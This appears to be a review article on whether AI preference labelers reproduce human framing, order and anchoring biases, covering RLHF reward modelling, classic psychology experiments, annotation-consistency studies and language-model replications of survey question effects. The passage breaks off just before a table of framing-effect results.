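# Do AI Preference Labelers Reproduce or Erase the Framing, Order and Anchoring Effects in Human Preferences?

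## Preference labels, constructed preferences and the effects in question

A preference label records a judgment that one language model response is better than another, or a score for a single response. Developers use these labels to train and evaluate language models. Many labels come from human annotators, who are usually paid, and many others now come from AI labelers, which are language models prompted to make the same comparisons. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that human judgments of this kind shift with details that ought not to matter, such as the wording of the question, the order of the options or a number the person has just seen. AI labelers are trained on text that people wrote, and they may have the same biases, lack them or have different ones.

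### From labels to a reward model

Developers use most preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is attractive because developers don't have to write down what a good response is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections and plain language among the kinds of feedback that can replace a hand-written objective.

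In the most common version of the task, an annotator sees a user's request with two responses side by side and marks the better one. Other projects show one response and ask for a score. An AI labeler receives the same criteria, request and responses as text, with an instruction to answer with a letter or a number. Developers can use that answer as the label, or use the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and the rest of the pipeline is the same as with human labels. With either kind of labeler, someone has to decide how to word the question, which response to put first and whether to show example scores.

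Lambert distinguishes this training from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference labels are used mostly where no such check exists, for style and for subtle preferences that people find hard to quantify.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s:

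P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A to a given request. The sigmoid turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. To fit the scores to the labels, the training program computes a penalty for each label, −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the labeler's choice, and adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If annotators pick A over B three times in four, the best-fitting scores are 1.10 apart. Adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged because the formula uses only the gaps.

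The formula includes only the quality of each response and chance, with no term for the wording of the question or for which response came first. It places all responses on one scale, so preferences have to be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). The gaps between responses also have to add up, so if A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C 90% of the time. When one person answers differently on two occasions, the formula treats the difference as random variation around a fixed gap.

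That amounts to a theory about people, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) spell out in *Position*. In this theory, each annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures it, and pooling the annotators' labels recovers the true signal. The researchers think the theory works reasonably well when annotators agree on what they are judging, already hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort those views. Comparisons between responses that clearly differ in quality plausibly meet these conditions. The researchers also grant that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that a developer can defend training on that preference.

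The trouble is that the same 75% can come about in other ways. Imagine annotators with no view of the matter who pick whichever response comes first three times in four, and a dataset in which A always comes first. The reward model learns a gap of 1.10 in A's favor, and the gap has nothing to do with A. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude. Shuffling the order would bring the figure back to 50%. It would do nothing about wording, though, since every annotator usually reads the same question. (In two real annotation datasets Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that was systematic and leaned in particular directions.)

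### Four effects and the experiments behind them

Theories of rational choice have long assumed the same stability in preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, divides this assumption into two parts, both of which people violate. Description invariance means that a preference does not depend on how the options are described, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on the method of asking.

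A **framing effect** is a change in the answer when the same content is worded differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. Another 155 people chose between the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, even though saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by saying that people tend to avoid gambles over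 gains and accept them over losses.

The effect is the difference between the two percentages, 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. With groups of this size, sampling error gives a range of roughly 40 to 60 points. Each respondent read only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual giving inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least about half of the people would have answered the other version differently. A similar test in labeling would ask some annotators which response is more helpful and others which is less unhelpful.

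An **order effect** is a change in the answer when questions or options come in a different sequence. When the options are two responses shown side by side, it is usually called position bias. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported a study in which 52 passersby in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers raised it, though Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have done so to avoid looking silly.

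Identical stockings make it easy to test for an order effect because they don't differ in quality. When two responses differ, a researcher has to show them in both orders to separate the effect of position from that of quality. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The order effect is 20 points, and the average of 60% is the closest measure of a preference for A that these data provide.

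Human order effects favor different positions in different tasks. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists earlier experiments in which people favored the middle of a row of items such as chairs, highlighter pens, chewing gum or pictures of faces. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues had people taste two to five wines one after another and found a large advantage for the first. Whether an AI labeler that leans towards the first response resembles people therefore depends on which human task it is compared with.

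An **anchoring effect** is a shift in an estimate or score towards a number seen beforehand, even an uninformative one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

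The standard measure, the anchoring index, divides the movement in the estimates by the distance between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates moved one for one with it. The same index can be calculated for scores in a labeling task. If annotators who have just seen a colleague's score of 3 out of 10 give a response an average of 6, and those who have seen a 9 give it an average of 7.5, the index is (7.5 − 6) / (9 − 3) = 0.25.

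In a **response-mode effect**, people prefer one item when they choose between items but another when they rate each item singly. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted this effect for gambles and demonstrated it in 1971. Two years later they published a repeat of the experiment, run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, and Slovic's review gives the figures. A typical pair consisted of a safe bet (11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, 1 in 12 of losing 24) and a long shot (2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, 10 in 12 of losing 5). Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Players split about evenly when they chose between the bets. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

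This is a preference reversal, and part of the explanation is a kind of anchoring. People naming a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little for the risk. When researchers replaced cash with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which offer less of a starting point for a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Other gaps between response modes are wider. In a problem about two road-safety programs, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other groups instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that program.

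If one developer collects choices and another collects scores, they could thus train towards opposite rankings of the safe bet and the long shot from the same annotators, and no single r can fit both rankings.

### Whether people have the preferences they report

In "The Construction of Preference," Slovic thinks the research best fits the view that people construct preferences while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient, rather than reading them off a "master list." They start from a convenient number and adjust, rely on the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or look for a reason that would justify a choice. A different question makes different things salient and so produces a different answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic add in a later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, that people use whatever cues are available, including misleading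 ones.

Slovic applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, and his examples include careers, surgical treatments and the value of clean air. Judging which of two chatbot answers handles a bereaved user better seems like a question of that sort, but judging which one correctly names the capital of Australia does not.

The gambling experiments offended economists, and some tried to make the result disappear. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. People still reversed their preferences when Grether and Plott added incentives, allowed them to express indifference, controlled for order and had economists run the sessions.

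Plott later gave the economists' side its best-known statement, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He observes that economists have mostly taken no interest in what goes on inside people's heads, and instead study choices in settings such as markets and committees. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, uses quotations to set out Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that each person has coherent preferences but does not necessarily reveal them when a task is new. Rationality is "a process of discovery" in which people with enough incentive and experience reach considered choices that reflect their underlying preferences. On this view, the four effects are errors people make because they are inexperienced at a task.

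Some evidence fits this view. In experiments where people lost money each time their prices contradicted their choices, they stopped contradicting themselves, and this consistency carried over to new gambles. The gap between what people demand to sell a thing and what they would pay to buy it also tends to shrink over repeated auctions. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which participants eventually learned most, though not all, of their preferences, and reversed their choices mainly in early rounds. However, the experimenters had assigned each participant a value for every fictitious good, so the participants had definite values to discover. Slovic disputes that people have such values for real goods.

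Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that the market results show discovery at all. Few people in ordinary life meet a trader who punishes each inconsistency within minutes. And in repeated auctions people's bids drift towards the prices they have just seen, even where those prices carry no information about what the good is worth to them. This drift is closer to anchoring, though it can look like people finding their true values. In an experiment that controlled for the drift, Loomes and colleagues found that the buying-and-selling gap still decayed with repetition, but preference reversal did not. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for the hypothesis mixed, while noting several experiments in which choices converged towards rational benchmarks. That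 seems fair, since practice removes some anomalies in some settings but nobody has shown that it removes them in general.

Daniel Kahneman, as Sugden documents, took a position between the camps. He rejected Plott's hypothesis in 1996 because it treats rational behavior as self-explanatory and uses psychology only to explain mistakes. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur to judge distance in clear air as well, so one theory has to cover both accurate and mistaken judgments. But he also thought that people often know which of their conflicting answers is more truly theirs. Someone who has lost a theater ticket may refuse to buy another, then change their mind after considering the case of losing the same sum in cash. In the disease problem, by contrast, people confronted with their two answers were "dumbfounded," and neither wording seemed more revealing to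 them. These were informal observations, and Sugden remained skeptical of the "true self" behind them. If Kahneman was right, though, there is an answer that the person would endorse on reflection for some of the four effects, but there may not be one for the others.

Annotation provides few of the conditions that Plott's hypothesis requires. An annotator typically sees a pair of responses once, gets no feedback on the choice, and loses nothing by choosing badly. So even someone who accepts the hypothesis has little reason to expect the labels to reflect discovered preferences. Whether labels without framing, order and anchoring effects would represent the annotator more faithfully, or only be more consistent, depends on whether annotators have underlying preferences to discover.

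### What a repeat on a language model can show

To repeat one of these experiments on a model, researchers ask it both versions of the question many times, or read off the probabilities of its answers, and then subtract as before. The results for the disease problem might look like this. The figures in the first row are real and the rest are invented.

| | Certain option, "saved" wording | Certain option, "die" wording | Difference |
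|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1981 | 72% | 22% | +50 |
| Model with a human-like effect | 70% | 25% | +45 |
| Model with no effect | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Model with a larger effect | 98% | 3% | +95 |
| Model with a reversed effect | 30% | 65% | −35 |

A human-like difference in a model's answers is only limited evidence that the model resembles people, because the percentages measure different things. The 72% in the top row is a share of people, who differ from one another, whereas 70% for a model is a share of repeated runs of the same system. A model that answers almost identically every time will tend to show either no effect or a swing close to 100 points, so some "larger than human" effects may reflect that uniformity more than any special sensitivity to wording.

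A difference of zero also has several possible causes. The model may respond only to the content, or it may choose the certain option every time, whatever the content. The experiment may also be too small. With 100 runs per version and answers near an even split, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points is hard to tell from chance. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out another possible cause for factual estimates, which is that a model that has the exact figure from its training may reasonably ignore both anchors. An index of zero then reflects what the model has stored and is little evidence of how it would handle a question without a stored answer, which is the usual situation when it scores an essay.

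The same study separates anchors that deserve attention from those that do not. It sets the high anchor at 1.5 times the true value and the low one at the true value divided by 1.5, and computes the index on logarithms so that equal proportional changes count equally at any size. For a true value of 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. If the model answers 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one, the index is ln(330/270) / ln(450/200) ≈ 0.25. The study presents the same anchors both as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and as values from a "reliable reference source." The index for the reference source minus the index for the random number measures how much the model distinguishes between the two. This difference matters for preference labels because a labeler may have good reason to move towards an expert colleague's score but not towards a random number.

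Researchers measure anchoring in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine the result they report. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares an anchored question with a version that has no anchor, and records answers on an 11-point percentage scale, which is coarse enough to hide a small shift. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the usual anchoring index for some questions but takes its absolute value, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor would score the same as one whose estimates moved equally far towards it. It also counts anchoring as obvious only when the difference is statistically significant and the index exceeds 0.4, a threshold that the wheel-of-fortune result, at 0.36, would not have met. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) gives models the original anchors of 10 and 65, keeps the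 sign of the shift, and sorts outcomes into shifts towards the anchor, shifts away from it and no directional shift.

A model may also be sensitive to changes that people ignore, which a table like the one above would not show. For example, it might give the same answer to "saved" and "die" but change it when the programs are named 1 and 2 instead of A and B, or when an extra line break follows the question. Researchers find this only if they vary such details on purpose, and nothing in a classic experiment suggests doing so, because its designers had no reason to suspect that a line break mattered. People may not ignore these changes either, so researchers also need a human control group that receives the same ones.

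## Evidence that human labels for AI training are partly constructed

An AI labeler can reproduce framing, order and anchoring effects in human preference labels only if those labels contain them. The classic experiments on these effects used gambles and imaginary diseases, and comparing two chatbot answers may be easier. Some researchers have searched existing datasets for people who scored the same thing differently. Others have run experiments that change the question, the layout of the task or what annotators see beforehand.

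### Four types of response and how to tell them apart

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses into four types. Non-attitudes contain no information about the annotator's values, and constructed preferences contain some. Measurement artifacts come from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or a response that the annotator didn't read. Genuine preferences reflect what the annotator values, even if the view isn't fully settled. The researchers would drop non-attitudes from training data, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, fix tasks that produce artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

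A single answer does not show which type it is. Developers usually see a person's score for an item under only one set of conditions, such as the time, wording, order and instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues propose collecting scores under two sets of conditions whose differences should not affect the answer, and counting how often the scores match. On a 100-point scale, they treat scores within 15 points of each other as a match. If someone scores 20 items twice and 14 pairs of scores match, that person's consistency is 14/20 = 0.7.

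If a person answers the same question inconsistently at different times, that suggests non-attitudes, meaning the person has no real opinion on it. If only the wording differs, inconsistency suggests constructed preferences, and if only the order differs, it suggests that the person is settling for the first acceptable answer. Another test compares a person's answers to different items about the same value. None of these tests would detect that two annotators read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive, because each could be perfectly consistent.

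### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated scores in the PRISM dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 people talked to language models about topics of their choosing and scored the responses. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the underlying numbers to avoid anchoring. They scored up to four models' responses to their opening message, then continued with the model they had rated highest and scored two of its responses at each later turn.

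In 44 cases, one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. When a model repeated the user's message, one person scored that reply 47 and 1. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

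The researchers acknowledge that these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because they only examined cases where the scores conflicted. Their classification rule also partly determined the results. They identified non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries in that class.

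Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as separate occasions. Participants scored two responses from the same model at each later turn, and both could easily be the same short reply, such as "You're welcome!" Someone asked to score two identical replies together might assume that they differ and score them differently, much as shoppers found differences between identical stockings. The different scores would then be an effect of the task rather than a change of mind.

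Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure needs more caution than the individual cases because it seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs that share the user's message but not necessarily the response, and different responses to one message often deserve different scores. Among the 683 closely matched pairs in their main count, 136 (about 20%) conflicted.

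### Similar requests with different wording

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harm, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near matches with software that measures similarity of meaning, and found seven pairs. One researcher judged that the requests were equivalent in three pairs and differed in how harmful they were in the other four.

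| "Equivalent" pair | Average harm score, first version | Average harm score, second version | People whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator scored one of the two reactor requests 100 and the other 0.

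A large gap between one person's scores may reflect unstable scoring rather than a framing effect. In the app pair, more than a fifth of people changed their scores by over 30 points, but the average changed by only 1.1 because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled. The wording may have affected people in opposite ways, but unstable scoring would produce the same pattern, and that noise would mostly average out with enough annotators. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift in one direction.

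The two reactor requests also differ slightly. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms," and the other how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator could reasonably think the first sounds more like sabotage. To build the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. A closely matching pair may therefore consist of two versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. In the Goldman Sachs pair, one version asks which degrees the company's executives commonly hold and the other where its chief executive studied. These are different questions, though equally harmless.

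The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a baseline for how much people's ratings change when the wording stays the same. If 15% of people would move by more than 30 points when rating the same words again, then new wording explains almost none of the 16.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own survey with two pairs of reworded harm requests and found a significant shift in one pair, but they had only 15 participants.

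### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. They measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected in a random set of that person's scores. A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as across random requests. Most people's ratios were below 1. People with below-median ratios rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios.

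The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two together, since (17 + 11)/150 = 18.7%, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Attributing those changes to inconsistency would also require knowing how many verdicts change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

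More seriously, the ratio may rate annotators as less consistent because they tell requests apart. Li and colleagues selected requests that range from benign to dangerous. Suppose one annotator scores five requests about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while another scores them at 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. If both spread their scores widely across the whole dataset, the second will count as far more consistent. The second also has the higher average, 88 against 50. Annotators with stable but different standards could therefore produce the reported link between consistency and severity.

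Some critics expect inconsistency to average out, or would handle it with a richer statistical model of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments, so it can't be symmetric noise. Their reply is much weaker if the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish mild requests from severe ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model, and the formal case for relying on consistent respondents comes later.

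### Whether inattention explains the results

Annotators may also contradict themselves because they aren't paying attention. Someone who gives a rating of 47 to a model that only repeated the user's message probably didn't read the reply. If carelessness explains most of the conflicts, developers need better screening and clearer tasks, and have less reason to worry about whether annotators' preferences exist.

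Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items reliably, and that it varies with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not explain. But they give no figures for the attentive group, and their classification by content is partly circular. They also tried to predict inconsistency from demographic and psychological traits, with almost no success. This rules out some simple ways of screening annotators, but it is weak evidence on whether inattention causes the inconsistency, because anyone's attention can lapse.

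Randomized experiments are better suited to this objection. Random clicking makes scores noisier, but random assignment should spread careless people across the groups, so clicking alone should not push one group's average away from another's. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of driving videos to help train a self-driving car. One drive in each pair was faster and the other more cautious, and both were legal. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, leaving 46 people in each.

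Participants who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious drives than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis kept only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. So what people see before labeling can shift their labels, even if they pass attention checks. But the shift may be sensible, because a person who thinks the car is clumsy has a good reason not to encourage it to drive fast.

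*Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports a similar result in a setting closer to content moderation. Average harm ratings were 3.12 among 60 people who completed an elicitation step that drew on their lived experience, and 2.78 among 44 people in a control group. The theory of constructed preferences predicts this difference, since the step made certain considerations more salient. But the same difference would be expected if the step helped people use knowledge they already had, and the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

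Some of what people want from AI seems stable. When 530 PRISM participants returned two years later, Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had originally written about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people may be inclined to endorse their own words, and annotators have failed to notice when researchers swapped their choices, as a later section describes. Even if these general preferences are stable, someone who wants an AI to be honest and concise still has to decide which of two particular answers fits that better, and wording and order could influence the decision.

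### Changing the question while the goal stays the same

In most labeling tasks, nobody knows what the annotator really wants. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by teaching all participants the same goal. Participants learned the scoring rules of a grid-based delivery game and then compared short stretches of two routes. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

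In a simple version of the game, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose two routes start at the same place and last three moves. Route A picks up a coin and ends eight moves from the destination, while route B picks up nothing and ends four moves away. So far A has −3 + 1 = −2 points and B has −3. If the player makes the best moves from there and finds no more coins, A finishes with −2 − 8 + 50 = 40 and B with −3 − 4 + 50 = 43. The sigmoid formula used for reward models gives a 73% chance of preferring A based on points so far, but a 5% chance based on final scores. A person who knows the rules perfectly can choose either route, depending on whether they think the question is about points so far or final scores.

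The question about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards counting points so far, and the question about decision-making moved them slightly towards judging the quality of play. Only the first shift was statistically significant. When the researchers fitted a reward function using the rule each question was meant to encourage, the resulting driver came close to the best possible score more often than one trained on answers to the neutral question.

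The evidence is thin because each group had only nine people. The significance test also compares individual labels, and since each person gave many, the result probably looks stronger than it is. In a follow-up with random teleporting tunnels and ten people per group, neither new wording moved choices significantly towards its intended rule. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved people significantly towards an unintended rule. The effects on the learned reward were mixed.

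The experiment shows how labels can change while people's goals stay the same, but it doesn't demonstrate a framing effect in the strict sense, because the questions were about different things. The improvement in the learned reward depended on matching the question to the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the rules they studied largely coincide when annotators judge single chatbot responses, so their result may matter more for long conversations and for agents that act over many steps.

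### Layout and order in annotation tasks

The clearest evidence about layout comes from an older kind of labeling. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in late 2022 to mark 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three annotations of every tweet in each layout.

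| Layout | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

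People used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the labels together may have led them to distinguish the two more sharply. In the last two layouts, each label was more common when its question came first. Kern and colleagues could not tell whether this was an order effect or fatigue, because people had already labeled up to 50 tweets by the time they reached the second question. They also report an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues in which people marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

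The effect of layout carried over to models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT model, an early type of language model, on the labels from each layout. They compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For offensive language, alpha was 0.68 to 0.75 between the model trained on the one-screen labels and the other models, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the others. The pattern did not appear for hate speech. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts, which would be surprising if each model had learned a standard specific to its layout.

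Later work suggests that the order of items also matters. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Giving each annotator a different random order, as the Estonian researchers did, prevents the effect from systematically biasing the scores of particular texts, but it makes the annotators disagree more. An AI labeler that receives each text in a separate prompt would not reproduce this effect, because it cannot carry anything over from the previous text.

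### Which effects remain untested

None of these experiments varied framing, order and anchors separately while people compared chatbot responses. Kern and colleagues changed order along with other layout features, and the labels they collected were not preferences. Apart from the 15-person survey, the evidence on wording comes from prompts that differ in content or questions that differ in meaning.

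Anchoring has the least evidence. The PRISM researchers hid the numbers to prevent it. Li and colleagues showed every annotator the same example requests for scores of 0 and 100, so we cannot tell from their data how other examples would have affected the scores. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each route's points without telling people to use them, and choices moved strongly towards the route with more points. But those numbers were correct and relevant, unlike the arbitrary wheel-of-fortune numbers in the classic anchoring experiment.

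A direct test would randomly assign annotators different wordings, orders or example scores for the same pairs of responses, and would repeat some items unchanged to measure how much labels change anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add $250. Giving two wordings to different annotators requires no extra labels, though someone must write the second version.

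## Survey question experiments repeated on language models

Survey researchers test the effects of wording and order by randomly assigning respondents to different question wordings or orders. Since the 1980s, the American General Social Survey has asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor," an experiment described in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017). Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, recounts a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when they had just answered the same question about Al Gore.

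Survey question experiments are easy to repeat on a language model because a survey question is already a short text with a list of options. Like many preference labels, the answers are judgments that nobody can mark as correct.

### Pairs of questions and a control with typos

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first systematic comparisons in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* They took opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans from a pool assembled for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' opinions with the public's. They then wrote a second version of each question, changed in a way that earlier experiments had found to shift people's answers.

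| Alteration | Pairs of questions | What people tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between two views becomes "Wouldn't you agree…?" | 176 | Agree more often |
| "Allow" becomes "forbid" | 40 | Say yes to forbidding less often than they say no to allowing |
| The options appear in reverse order | 271 | Favor options near the top of a written list |
| "Don't know" joins the options | 126 | Choose the middle option less often |
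| A middle option appears or disappears | 126 | Stay near the midpoint when there is no middle option |

The first two rows are framing effects and the third is an order effect. The last two change the available answers, so a shift there is less surprising.

The researchers showed a model each version of the question with lettered options and asked it to answer with a letter, repeating this until they had 50 valid answers per version. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so that the answers followed the model's probabilities. Then they compared how often the model chose the relevant option in the two versions.

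One original question asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version asks, "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now," and offers yes and no. Suppose a model chooses "more united" 18 times out of 50 (36%) and "yes" 27 times out of 50 (54%). Its answers have shifted by 18 percentage points in the same direction as people's answers. With so few answers, a shift that large on one question could be due to chance, so Tjuatja and colleagues averaged the shifts over all 176 pairs and tested whether the average differed from zero.

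As a control, they also made versions of the original questions with typos, by replacing letters, swapping them or scrambling the middles of words. If the model in the example chooses "more united" 17 times out of 50 when the original question has typos, that is a shift of −2 points. A model that moves as much for a misspelling as for "Wouldn't you agree" is probably sensitive to changes in text generally, and its response to the leading question is weak evidence of whether it shares a human bias.

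The researchers assumed that people ignore the typos, based on research into how people read jumbled words. They did not test the altered questions on a human sample. The assumption seems safe for a stray wrong letter, but less obviously so when every long word in a questionnaire is scrambled, because people who can read such a question might still take it less seriously.

Some of the pairs are also flawed. Tjuatja and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, from 2023, prints seven of the "allow" and "forbid" pairs. In one, the original question is about whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people react to public displays, while the altered one is about companies tracking their employees' attendance. Someone could consistently accept the first and want to forbid the second. There are only 40 pairs of this type, so a few flawed ones could noticeably change the average.

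### Results for models from 2023

The nine models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Six were Llama 2 models in three sizes, each with a base version trained only to predict text and a chat version also trained with RLHF. The other three were two versions of GPT-3.5 and Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 was left out because it gave a valid answer only about 21 times in 50, often starting to explain that it was a language model.

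No model matched the human pattern on all five alterations, and every model reacted to at least one kind of typo. Wording questions with "Wouldn't you agree" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 5.5 points on average, but scrambling letters in the original questions made it choose the same options 28.7 points less often. The base version of Llama 2 70B came closest to people, with shifts that counted as human-like on four alterations. On the fifth, which used the word "forbid," it moved 42 points in the opposite direction from people.

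Tjuatja and colleagues concluded that chat models were less sensitive than base models to wording but more sensitive to typos. The average shifts for the two framing effects are below, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model shifted in the same direction as humans.

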